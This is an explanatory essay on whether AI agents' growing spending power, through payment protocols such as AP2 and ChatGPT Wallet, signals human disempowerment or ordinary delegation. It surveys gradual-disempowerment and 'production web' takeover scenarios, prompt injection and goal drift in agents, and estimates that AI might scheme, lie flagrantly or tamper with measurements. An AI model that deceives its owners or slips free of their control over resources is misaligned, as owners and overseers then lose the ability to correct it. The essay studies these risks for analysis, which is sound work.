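# Does growing AI economic agency signal human disempowerment or ordinary automation?

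## What AI economic agency is and why its growth can be read in opposite ways

AI economic agency is the power of an AI system to decide how to use money or other assets, within any limits its owner has set. These systems are AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in many steps and operate websites and other software. The owner, whom lawyers and economists call the principal, is the person or organisation that the agent acts for and whose money it uses. By late 2026, agents could pay for consumer goods, and card networks were preparing them to choose suppliers for businesses too. Some researchers see growth in this activity as an early sign that people are losing control of the economy, while others see it as one more kind of automation.

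One example of this agency is a shoe purchase described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the manual for a set of rules that Google announced in September 2025 to let agents pay merchants. The agent's owner wants a gold limited-edition shoe in a women's size 9. On a screen, the owner approves the purchase of one pair from a named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour, and then leaves. The agent finds the shoe at the shop for $199 and signs for the order, paying with the owner's card. The example's timestamps put the agent's two signatures 13 and 19 seconds after the approval.

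The owner chose the product, the shop, the maximum price and the deadline, and the shop set the price. The agent only judged whether the offer met the conditions and chose when to buy. This small decision is enough to make the $199 agent-directed spending, meaning a payment whose recipient, timing or amount an AI agent chose. If the owner had listed forty acceptable shoes and ten shops, the agent would have made nearly every choice, but the payment would look the same in any total of agent spending.

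### Paying, choosing, managing and owning

Discussions of AI agents with wallets conflate several powers. The most limited is the power to execute a payment. A bank's software does this every month for a standing order, but nobody says the software has economic agency, because a person chose the recipient, amount and date.

Economic agency begins when an AI chooses what to buy. Fortune (2026) describes a Mastercard plan under which a coffee shop preparing a launch could authorise an agent to buy its advertising campaign from web and ad providers. Once the shop had decided to run a campaign, the agent would choose which suppliers to pay.

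Managing assets goes further, because an agent can use the proceeds of one choice to fund the next. Assets that an AI agent invests or reinvests are agent-managed capital, whoever legally owns them. Some planned purchases come close to asset management. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits the user sets. They would then be buying inputs for their own work.

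Ownership is a separate, legal matter. In the shoe purchase, the user owns the card and the money throughout. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises the possibility that some AI systems may come to own themselves in effect, which would leave no owner to call them back. But people can also lose control of assets they still legally own, if an agent makes almost all the decisions about them.

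### What a mandate records and what a signature proves

A mandate is a recorded authorisation that sets what an agent may buy, within what limits and for how long. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses two. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the provider of the card credential, the card network and the merchant's payment processor. An owner who won't be present for the purchase approves both in "open" form, as conditions, and the agent later "closes" them by tying them to a specific basket.

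To buy the shoes, the agent first drafts the conditions and sends them to a trusted surface, a screen that runs deterministic code with no language model. The owner reads them there and confirms, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then gets the open mandates signed, with the agent's public key included so that no other agent can use them. Next, the shop signs a description of the basket, including the price. The agent uses its private key to sign the closed mandates, which contain a hash of the shop's description. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and it would no longer match if anyone altered the description. The shop then checks the basket against the owner's conditions, and the credential provider does the same for the payment. If the checking software does not recognise a condition, that condition counts as failed. Finally, the agent receives signed receipts.

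Conditions can be much looser than these. AP2 also lets an owner set a list of permitted shops, a range of amounts, a total budget, a window of dates, or a schedule for recurring payments.

The setup determines whose signature counts as the owner's. In one arrangement, the owner holds a digital credential that works with many different agents, and merchants trust the outside issuer of that credential. In the other, the agent's provider signs with its own key once the owner has consented, and merchants trust the provider. The sample mandate for the shoes carries a provider's key. The provider must keep the agent from accessing that key, but AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, allows one company to fill several or all of the roles in a purchase.

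If the signatures are valid, the record proves that the owner, or a provider vouching for the owner, approved these limits and that the order fell within them. In a dispute, it is also evidence of what each party saw. But Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that no signature can show that an agent understood its owner's preferences correctly or acted in the owner's interest. Wagman adds that no settled rule determines who bears the loss on an authorised purchase that the owner never wanted.

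AP2's designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page, for example, redirects an agent. So they treat every agent as a potential attacker and rely on the limits to cap losses. Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned objective, over a long task or under competing pressures. The same limits cap the damage from drift, but an agent with a generous budget can still drift a long way without exceeding them.

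Mandates also help distinguish two ways of taking back control. Revocation withdraws an agent's authority to spend, for example by cancelling the mandate before the hour is up. An override stops or reverses one decision but leaves that authority in place, as when the owner returns the shoes under the shop's 30-day policy and lets the agent keep shopping. AP2's designers recommend the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, so that its authority lapses even if the owner forgets about it. Revocation and overrides are both harder in a delegation chain, where one agent passes part of its authority or task to another. The current specification does not cover such chains.

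### Approving a purchase and approving an instruction

The shoe buyer approved an instruction in advance, whereas OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, requires approval of each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a security check for every purchase as one of the product's main features. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and opened it first to US Pro subscribers.

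Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and confirms with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card details. Each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

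An agent in this arrangement cannot pay until a person has seen the final price, but it may still do much of the choosing. If it found the product and filled the basket, a user who hasn't looked elsewhere can do little more than accept or decline. Whether the payment counts as agent-directed spending depends on whether the user or the agent picked the shop, which a card statement doesn't show.

The companies expect users to eventually stop approving each purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI foresees users handing purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or time period. According to Fortune, Visa expected in June 2026 that most agent purchases would at first send the consumer a notification to approve. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks this safeguard will not and should not last, and calls an agent that needs approval every time "a faster checkout button".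 OpenAI and Visa have products to sell, so their forecasts are weak evidence of how much authority people will hand over, though better evidence of what the companies are working towards.

A person who approves payments in advance reviews the conditions for spending rather than each purchase. With the sample values in AP2's documentation, one approval could cover twelve monthly payments up to a total of $1,000, and the owner would see none of the twelve baskets beforehand. The owner gives each payment less attention but does not necessarily have less control, since carefully drafted conditions may constrain an agent more tightly than approving each payment out of habit.

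### When delegation becomes disempowerment

All of this is delegation, and people delegated their spending to stewards, brokers and purchasing departments long before they delegated it to software. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill defines an agent as acting for its user in a documented, limited and revocable way, so the ability to take authority back is part of the definition.

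Disempowerment means that people lose both effective influence over outcomes and any realistic means of restoring it. This definition comes from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which applies it to humanity's influence over the long-term course of civilisation. The paper argues that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It also holds that neither dependence nor a temporary interruption of control is enough by itself.

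Sienicki and Sienicki separate two quantities that are easy to confuse. They write H(t) for people's effective influence at time t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Q for the probability of avoiding permanent loss of that influence once some hazardous process F is under way:

Q = P(no permanent loss of agency | F)

H and Q are conceptual shorthand, and nobody has a calibrated way to measure either, but the distinction is still useful. A society that let agents make nearly every purchase but could take those decisions back next month might have a low H and a Q close to 1. It would be in less danger than a society with a higher H but no working way to dismiss its agents. Total agent-directed spending is at best a loose indicator of H, given how little the shoe buyer gave away, and it provides no direct information about Q.

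The strict definition makes disempowerment hard to recognize in time. A means of restoration can disappear without anyone noticing until someone tries to use it, and conclusive proof that the loss is permanent would come too late to act on. Kulveit and colleagues more loosely call people disempowered when they cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, though the process they describe also ends in an effectively irreversible loss. A timely warning has to rely on early signs, and growing AI economic agency is one candidate.

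### Three readings of the same growth

The loss-of-control reading is that rising AI economic agency is an early sign of human disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to hand decisions about investment and supply to AI systems and puts firms that keep strict human oversight at a disadvantage, until people can no longer steer the economy or regain the ability to do so.

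The revocable-delegation reading is that the growth is ordinary delegation, which owners can end when it stops serving them. People let agents spend more because it saves them time or money, and a mandate that caps spending and expires in an hour is more restrictive than an employee's company card.

On the concentration reading, control stays with humans but is concentrated in a small group, mainly AI providers and their owners. A provider that signs on its users' behalf may one day also earn fees from the merchants its agents choose. Wagman warns that users cannot see this conflict of interest.

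These can overlap. Owners might keep full power to dismiss an agent and have only three companies from which to hire the next one.

### What a rising total can prove

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should move someone from one reading towards another. It compares how probable the observation is under each:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | reading A) / P(observation | reading B)

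A ratio of 1 means the observation is not evidence for either of the two over the other. The updated odds are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio.

Suppose agent-directed spending doubles within a year. Someone who fears loss of control would expect this because competition forces firms to hand over decisions. Someone who sees the growth as revocable delegation would expect it because agents get cheaper and better. Someone who sees it as concentration would expect it because providers profit from adoption and so push it. The table gives invented probabilities for this observation and, for contrast, another.

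| Reading | Spending doubles in a year | Most owners who try to revoke an agent's authority fail |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Revocable delegation | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Concentration | 0.95 | 0.20 |

A person who starts at odds of 1 to 4 for loss of control against revocable delegation gives loss of control a 20% chance, if those are the only two options. The doubling has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises that chance to roughly 21%. Its ratio between loss of control and concentration is exactly 1, so it doesn't favor either. Failed revocations have a ratio of 8 for loss of control against revocable delegation, which would move the same person to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. The probability of failed revocations under loss of control is only 0.40 because that reading concerns an early sign, and owners may still be able to revoke at an early stage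 even if the reading is right.

The 0.90 is open to dispute. If the probability of a doubling under revocable delegation were only 0.50, perhaps because cautious owners would hold back, the ratio would rise to 1.9 and the 20% would become about 32%. The weight of measured payment volumes as evidence therefore depends on how fast spending should grow when owners are firmly in charge, and nobody has a good estimate of that. A fall in spending could be more informative than a rise. If agents made a run of bad purchases and spending then dropped because owners revoked the agents' authority to spend, that would be strong evidence for revocable delegation.

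## The case that rising AI spending is an early sign of lost human control

Kulveit and five colleagues make the fullest case for the loss-of-control reading in *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025. They argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system disobeys an instruction or plots to seize power. To catch the process early, they suggest tracking AI influence with several measures, including "the scale of unsupervised AI spending".

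### Why economies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People steer these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need them. A firm that cannot run without workers has to offer wages and conditions they will accept, and a state funded by its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them healthy and educated. The influence people have from being needed is easy to underestimate because every economy so far has needed them.

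Kulveit and colleagues use the US economy as their baseline, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and labour receives about 60%. These shares shouldn't be added together, because one divides GDP by who buys the output and the other by who earns the income. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly puts consumption at more than two-thirds of GDP. Kulveit and colleagues treat labour's share as stable, but the investment manager PIMCO describes a downward trend since the 1980s, particularly since the 2000s, as technology helped firms draw on cheap labour around the world. That trend started long before AI agents, so a falling labour share is not by itself a sign that AI is displacing people.

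Most households pay for what they buy out of wages. If AI could do their work for less, they would lose income and, unless they got money from somewhere else, buy less. Firms would then have less reason to make what people want, as well as less need to employ them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that companies' need for human beings has limited activity that already does little for human well-being, such as zero-sum financial speculation, and that this limit would not apply to a profitable company made up mainly of AI workers.

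The argument is weakest where it assumes that people's spending would fall along with their wages. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) argues that an economy run entirely by AI should still serve people by supplying what their purchases show they want. People would need money to make those purchases, and they might have it if they still owned the machines. David Duvenaud, one of the six researchers, doubts that ownership would protect them for long. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, released in January 2026, he pointed to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Duvenaud called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and accepted that humans might keep a small share of the proceeds forever.

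### How people could lose control of obedient machines

The next step in the argument is competition. The 80,000 Hours profile illustrates it with a financial firm whose AI trading systems outperform human traders. The firm prospers, so its rivals adopt similar systems. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better strategy. The AI has followed its instructions throughout, and the board can still legally overrule it. But the board is worse off whenever it does so, and may not last if it does so often.

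Human influence can fall even if every AI does what its owner asks. Owners who each get the higher profits or cheaper supply chain they wanted can together create an economy that people cannot redirect, an outcome none of them asked for and none can prevent alone. Kulveit and colleagues add that trouble in one system spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to slow the replacement.

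A firm could replace its whole staff with AI and still have a person approve every payment, so the argument needs another premise to apply to unsupervised spending. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supplies one that the original paper left implicit: owners will increasingly let their AI systems act autonomously because that is more efficient, and owners who refuse will lose to those who don't. How much owners lose by refusing is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between, say, high-frequency trading and buying office supplies.

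The technology to let AI agents spend money without a person approving each transaction already exists. Takshashila Institution's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026) describes x402, a protocol designed to let agents pay for data and other digital services this way. An agent that buys hundreds of small pieces of data in an hour would be of little use if its owner had to confirm every purchase. But approving such purchases is tedious and the sums may be trivial, so this is weak evidence that firms will stop approving large ones.

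Other work suggests that human supervision could weaken even where firms keep it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" is unstable because people learn to judge work by first doing the routine parts of it. If firms automate entry-level jobs, they also stop training the people who would later check the machines. As a remedy, the paper proposes rebuilding that experience through AI-driven simulated practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams outcompete others through efficiency while their output drifts from what people working alone would value, economically important work could drift with them, even with a person on every team.

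*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the political half of the argument by analogy with rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and depend little on their citizens' work. On this view, a government that raised most of its revenue from AI capital would lose its incentive to look after its people. The paper's claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is an overstatement. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are ruled, so they illustrate lost influence better than destitution.

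By October 2026, the argument had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, which presented it in the context of a series of new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. In *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, Landymore (2026) reported that Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates the role of robots in workplaces, ranks gradual disempowerment as his top worry. Coverage like this is evidence that more people take the risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how much control anyone has lost.

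Proponents differ over how likely the whole sequence is. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70–80%, but he thinks the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a failure of AI alignment or a much faster takeover. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people were still better than AI at some important work, firms would keep needing them, and the first step of the argument would fail.

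### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of economic influence shrinks, though they may be getting richer. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get the resources they need, including food and shelter in the extreme case.

Suppose human consumers account for 70 units of spending in an economy of 100, and the economy then grows tenfold while their spending doubles. They can buy twice as much as before, but their share of spending has dropped from 70% to 14%. A firm deciding what to build next would now find most of its potential revenue among other buyers.

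Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, give an economists' version of this. In the second of the two stages they describe, AI systems produce most economic value and absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that bypass human consumption. Their model takes this to the limit, with one AI entity that owns all the capital and makes all the spending and investment decisions. Each period it spends some resources on its own goals, which the government cannot tax and which do people no good. The government taxes the rest, and people live on the revenue:

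human consumption = τ × γ × A × K

In the simplest version, the best tax rate for people, τ, equals the rate at which they discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. Each unit of the AI entity's capital yields A resources, and a fraction γ of these is left after the AI's own spending. What remains after tax becomes the next period's capital, so capital grows by a factor of (1 − τ) × γ × A. If γ × A is 1.2, a value the authors use in an example, that factor is 0.96 × 1.2, or about 1.15. Human consumption would then rise by about 15% a year, although people would never receive more than 4% of what the AI left over.

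These people are disempowered in relative terms but increasingly rich in absolute terms. Their comfort depends on the model's assumption that a government acting for them can still set and collect the tax. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this because a state funded by AI profits may have little incentive to represent its citizens. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. For example, a parliament might still vote on the tax every year but be unable to change it.

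Duvenaud expects something like the relative condition to come first and perhaps last a long time. Goods and services would become cheap, and people might enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy kept growing. He expects the danger to come later, once that economy has doubled often enough to make land, energy or some other basic resource scarce. People would then have to compete for it with systems that could use it more productively. If he is right, living standards are a poor guide to whether people are losing control, because they could keep rising until quite late.

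### The production web

In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a single entity holds all the capital, but many separate companies trading with one another could produce the same result. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of the ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a fictional story about such a "production web".

The scenario starts with software that helps managers make better decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly, and within a few years software and robots can do almost any job. Companies that keep human workers cannot match their automated rivals on price, so nearly every company either automates or fails. Life improves for most people at first, with cheaper products and generous severance pay. Then a group of automated companies becomes able to run without any outside input. The group includes companies in materials, construction, utilities,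 freight and similar industries, together with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything.

Two competitive pressures produce this result. Companies automate internally to work faster, and they prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close faster. This preference leads automated companies to trade with one another. If a human-run supplier takes a day to answer an enquiry and an automated one takes a second, an automated buyer has reason to choose the automated supplier even at the same price.

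Once the web of companies can sustain itself, it no longer needs people as workers or customers. The companies learned their goals by imitating human executives. These goals are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, and are not necessarily connected to human survival. Auditors cannot follow how the companies make things, and even the companies' directors cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities for basic needs and cannot shut them down without severe hardship. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

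A story can show at most that the outcome is coherent. Critch and Russell support parts of it with real cases. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many firms interacted to wipe more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, although no single firm was responsible. People later stepped in and reversed the damage, so the case supports the claim about diffuse responsibility better than the claim about irreversibility. Critch and Russell's example of irreversibility is the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. But people run oil companies, and much of the difficulty comes from the companies' lobbying and from customers who want fuel.

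*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a later variant in which robots gain legal personhood in 2030 and become the world's main producers and consumers. Stock indices come to depend on industries in which robots serve robots, and no longer reflect human prosperity. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes a milder separation, using a mathematical model of trade. In some equilibria, the more powerful AI agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones, and the outcome depends on who trades with whom as well as on how productive each agent is. An AI economy could ignore people without harming them, however. In Critch and Russell's story, the harm comes from the web's use of land, water and air that people also need.

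Current agents seem to be heading towards an economy less self-contained than a production web. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe an emerging layer of the economy in which agents transact at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. They expect this layer to be highly permeable, meaning closely connected to the human economy. That connection exposes people to the layer's failures, and the researchers warn of systemic economic risk and greater inequality. It also means that agents still respond to human demand, which a production web could do without. For example, an agent that pays another agent for data to plan someone's holiday is still serving a person.

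### Unsupervised spending as a warning sign

Labour's share of income shows who earns money but not who decides how to use it. A company could halve its payroll while its managers still made every decision, or keep all its staff while an AI chose every supplier. Unsupervised AI spending is an appealing indicator because it measures more directly who controls resources, and because it leaves records that make it easier to count than influence over culture or politics.

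They leave open how to tell helpful augmentation of people from harmful displacement. Suppose a manager who used to spend an hour comparing freight companies now has an agent do it. If the agent makes the choice the manager would have made, the manager has gained an hour and lost nothing. If after five years nobody at the company can tell a good freight contract from a bad one, the company has lost an important skill, but the payments look the same as before.

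The word "unsupervised" is also ambiguous. If supervision requires a person to approve each payment, the shoe purchase was unsupervised, as is any x402 payment an agent makes within a fixed budget. If an approved limit is enough, the purchase was supervised, but so is almost anything an agent does with a very large budget. The measured amount of unsupervised spending and its growth could therefore vary enormously with the definition.

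A leading indicator has to move early enough for someone to prevent or prepare for the harm it warns of, and it should rarely move when no harm follows. Economists watch the yield curve because short-term US government debt has usually started to pay more than long-term debt before a recession, with few false alarms, and they can check this pattern against many recessions. There is no known case of an economy lost to AI, so any judgement about unsupervised spending has to rest on the proposed mechanism.

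Unsupervised AI spending is a reasonably timely indicator. The argument is that firms will hand over decisions before people lose the ability to take them back, and 80,000 Hours expects early adopters to succeed at first, with signs of drift appearing only later. Unsupervised spending should rise during that successful phase. But the warning might come very early. If Duvenaud is right about a long comfortable period, spending and living standards could rise together for decades, and nobody could tell whether the warning was false or just early. The indicator could also miss the harm if people kept approving every payment but always followed the AI's recommendation.

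It does much worse on false alarms. Like total agent spending, it would also rise if owners were satisfied and firmly in charge, and a payment company could push it up just by making approvals easier to skip. Other observations that follow from the argument have weaknesses of their own:

| Step in the argument | What should change | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces human workers | Labour's share of income falls | The US share was falling before AI agents existed |
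| Firms hand over decisions | Unsupervised AI spending rises | It also rises when owners are satisfied and in control |
| Automated firms trade mainly with one another | Less of what the economy produces goes to human consumption | An ordinary investment boom has the same effect |
| People cannot reverse the change | Attempts to regain control fail | By then it may be too late to act |

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture how far economic action has moved to machines. It presents AI investment, company adoption, robot installations, data-centre electricity use and labour projections together. But these measure how much AI an economy uses and give little evidence of who controls it, so combining them with a measure of unsupervised spending would not remove the false alarms. It would be more useful to distinguish spending that owners could easily stop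 from spending they could not.

Unsupervised spending may be more informative if it fails to grow than if it grows. Mowshowitz assumes that efficiency will push owners to let their agents act alone. If agents became very capable and owners still insisted for years on approving every significant purchase, without losing business to competitors who didn't, that would cast serious doubt on his assumption, at least for the kinds of purchase in question.

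## The case that it is ordinary delegation that owners can withdraw

People who see growing agent spending as ordinary delegation can accept that competition will push firms to stop approving individual purchases. But a firm that lets an agent decide how to spend its money still owns the money and whatever the money buys. On this view, the firm can dismiss the agent, just as a client can dismiss a fund manager who makes all the decisions.

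### Owners keep the title and the surplus

Shareholders already delegate on this scale. Someone who owns shares in a large company doesn't choose its suppliers and probably couldn't name them. An investor in an index fund doesn't even choose the companies. Few people would say either has lost control of their money. They hold legal title, receive the profits, can see roughly how the investment is doing, and can sell or vote for different directors.

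Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to a whole economy in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages once AI made their labour worthless, but argues that humans would, by default, still own the capital. If AI systems earned no wages either, all income would come from capital and go to its human owners. AI systems could also invest that income for their owners, unless the systems were misaligned enough to sabotage the job.

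If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson expects those wages to be low, because firms can quickly build more computing power and so add more AI workers. If wages stayed high anyway, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. A simple formula shows what this would achieve:

human share of income = 1 − w × (1 − t)

Here w is the share of all income that AI systems earn as wages, and t is the tax rate on those wages. If AI systems took over the whole 60% of income that US labour now receives, and the tax rate was 50%, people would still get 70% of all income. The formula assumes that AI systems own no capital. If they could save and invest their after-tax wages, they would become owners too, and the human share could shrink year after year. Davidson's argument therefore depends at least as much on property law as on tax policy.

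Davidson also distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over title, which the argument about competition tends to conflate. An owner can avoid the handicap of checking every decision by letting an AI make as much money as possible with no oversight, and still keep the proceeds. Competition is therefore a reason to hand over decisions, but much less obviously a reason to hand over title. If this is right, unsupervised spending could rise to almost any level without any owner giving up a claim. But an owner with no oversight has only a claim, and its value depends on what happens when the owner tries to use it.

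Lower transaction costs would be enough to explain the growth in AI agents' economic activity. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), the economist Peyman Shahidi and colleagues treat agents as a way to reduce these costs, which come from finding a trading partner, negotiating and making a contract. People use an agent when the effort it saves is worth more than any loss in the quality of the decision. Spending by agents then rises as agents improve, and each owner can reconsider whether to use one. Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on welfare as an open empirical question and don't assume that everyone gains. For example, offers can clog a market when they take little effort to send.

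Even a real loss of relative human power might not be bad. Matthew Barnett made this point in a comment on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, noting that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that people generally don't regret it. Duvenaud used the same example as a warning. The aristocrats' decline looks good in hindsight largely because many other people gained from it. The comparison is reassuring only if gains to AI systems would matter in the same way, or if humans would end up as comfortable as the aristocrats did.

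### Supervising a machine that knows more

An owner can dismiss an agent for bad work only if someone can tell the work is bad. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control systems that outperform them, because the people who deploy a system decide how much power it has over its surroundings, however capable it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which took over physical work and left people to operate and supervise them. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. Engineers already limit what software can access, audit it and build in automatic cut-offs, and they don't need to be better than the software at its task to do any of this.

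Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms have a commercial reason to keep control, since a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes. This argument is persuasive for mistakes that the firm notices and pays for. A firm would stop using a purchasing agent that ordered ten times too much stock, for example. The incentive is much weaker when an agent makes money in a way that harms somebody else, and it may encourage the firm to give up control when the agent's judgement is better than its owner's. The board in the 80,000 Hours example lost money by overruling its AI, so its shareholders would have wanted less human control.

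Davidson suggests that letting AI make big decisions might be right, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI could get them more of what they want than they would get by deciding for themselves. Davidson compares keeping humans in charge of these decisions to leaving them to a ten-year-old. A person who can't follow a pension prospectus has more control over their retirement after hiring an honest adviser, even though they make fewer of the choices. This is true only if the adviser is honest, which the client may have no independent way to check.

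A gradual process should also leave time to correct it. Davidson argues that people would understand the problem much better once it had begun and could use AI to help solve it, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond. This is a good reason not to treat today's agent spending as an emergency. But the extra time helps only if people act on what they learn, and the response to climate change suggests they may not.

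### Three conditions

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic set out three conditions under which owners should be able to keep control. The most important is baseline alignment, which means that AI systems follow their creators' intentions well enough that creators can easily prevent flagrant lying or tampering with measurements if they want to. Some cheating would continue, as it does among companies today, but other AI systems could police it.

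The critic's next condition is that no powerful society gives AI systems strong property rights until people are fairly confident that they share human values. An AI-run business might get the legal status of a company, but humans would own its surplus. The critic also requires that there be no world war, because governments willing to fight a potentially ruinous war might sacrifice almost anything to win it.

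If all three conditions hold, owners know the consequences of what their AI systems do and can put those systems to other uses, and politicians can change a system that is plainly doing harm. The critic defended delegation as revocable on these conditions but did not take them for granted, and put the chance that AI capable of replacing humans would scheme against them at perhaps 20%. If it did not scheme, there was still perhaps a 10% chance that it would lie flagrantly despite some effort to prevent this. These estimates imply about a 28% chance that baseline alignment fails (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10). The critic also agreed that a society that lost any one of the conditions would struggle to get it back.

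One of the paper's co-authors replied, speaking only for themselves, that people could be seriously disempowered without any of the conditions fully failing. Businesses already do a lot of harm without outright lies, by optimising ruthlessly or presenting true facts misleadingly. The co-author expected the condition on property rights to fail first, in practice though not in law, because competition would give AI systems the power to make decisions that people would find hard to oversee. Another participant added that an AI needs no rights of its own if a human will lend it a bank account.

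The co-author, who had little idea what the companies in their own portfolio were doing, also doubted that owners today understand what they own. The co-author suspected that many chief executives don't know most of what goes on in their firms. A chief executive who does notice something harmful can close a department, but the harm continues if every competitor is doing the same thing.

The critic answered that shareholders do well despite their ignorance. Companies mostly act in their shareholders' interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares, and AI-run companies would presumably pay their shareholders too. The critic asked for a concrete story of how the owners would lose their purchasing power, with each step plausible, and didn't get one in that exchange.

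The critic has the stronger argument about the surplus, because nobody in the exchange gave a convincing reason why dividends would stop. The co-author's point about competitors still holds for direction, since a shareholder who receives every dividend may still be unable to change how an industry behaves. The comparison with shareholders also overlooks that they can safely remain ignorant only because auditors, regulators, journalists and short sellers check the accounts for them. If AI systems did all of that checking too, the owners' position would depend almost entirely on baseline alignment.

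### Misaligned AI or concentrated human power

Davidson reaches a similar conclusion by asking who would lose control. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few humans holding most of the power. If developers solved alignment, most people might still lose their wages, and with them much of their political influence. But the heads of the leading states and AI companies would have AI systems that followed their instructions, and Davidson can't see how those people would be disempowered.

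There might be only a few dozen of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where things were heading. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain because each can punish a betrayal later. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He bases this guess on a couple of days' reading, not on a model.

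Kulveit replied that this depends on what "aligned" means, and agreed with Davidson if it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. But Kulveit had a more ordinary standard in mind. By that standard, an aligned AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants without egregious errors. Kulveit argued that people could still lose control to AI systems that met this standard. Davidson disagreed, and said that gradual disempowerment with such systems would be much less worrying than AI that seeks power.

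Kulveit and Davidson also disagreed about whom an institution's AI would serve. Kulveit expects it to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Something similar is already normal. A purchasing department should refuse an order from the chief executive that breaks company policy, and so should an AI purchasing agent. But if AI agents ran every department and all of them held to existing policy, a chief executive who wanted to change course might have nobody to carry out the change. Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this and adjust the AI's goals. That seems a good objection for a company with one owner. It is weaker for a government, where giving one person the power to adjust those goals could itself amount to a coup.

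Davidson also objects that the loss-of-control reading requires AI to stay moderately misaligned for years, and that state may not last. Well-aligned systems would help researchers improve alignment further, while badly misaligned ones would sabotage the work or seek power openly, which is a different and more familiar danger.

Davidson then tried to write the best version of the disempowerment story, and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 frontier AI companies compete across several geopolitical blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. The AI systems sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own, but they give their users an advantage over other people. Users come to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue such aims, care less about the distant future, and choose AI systems that play down the risks. Cautious people keep some wealth by investing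 it, but they start fewer AI companies, so they become a shrinking minority.

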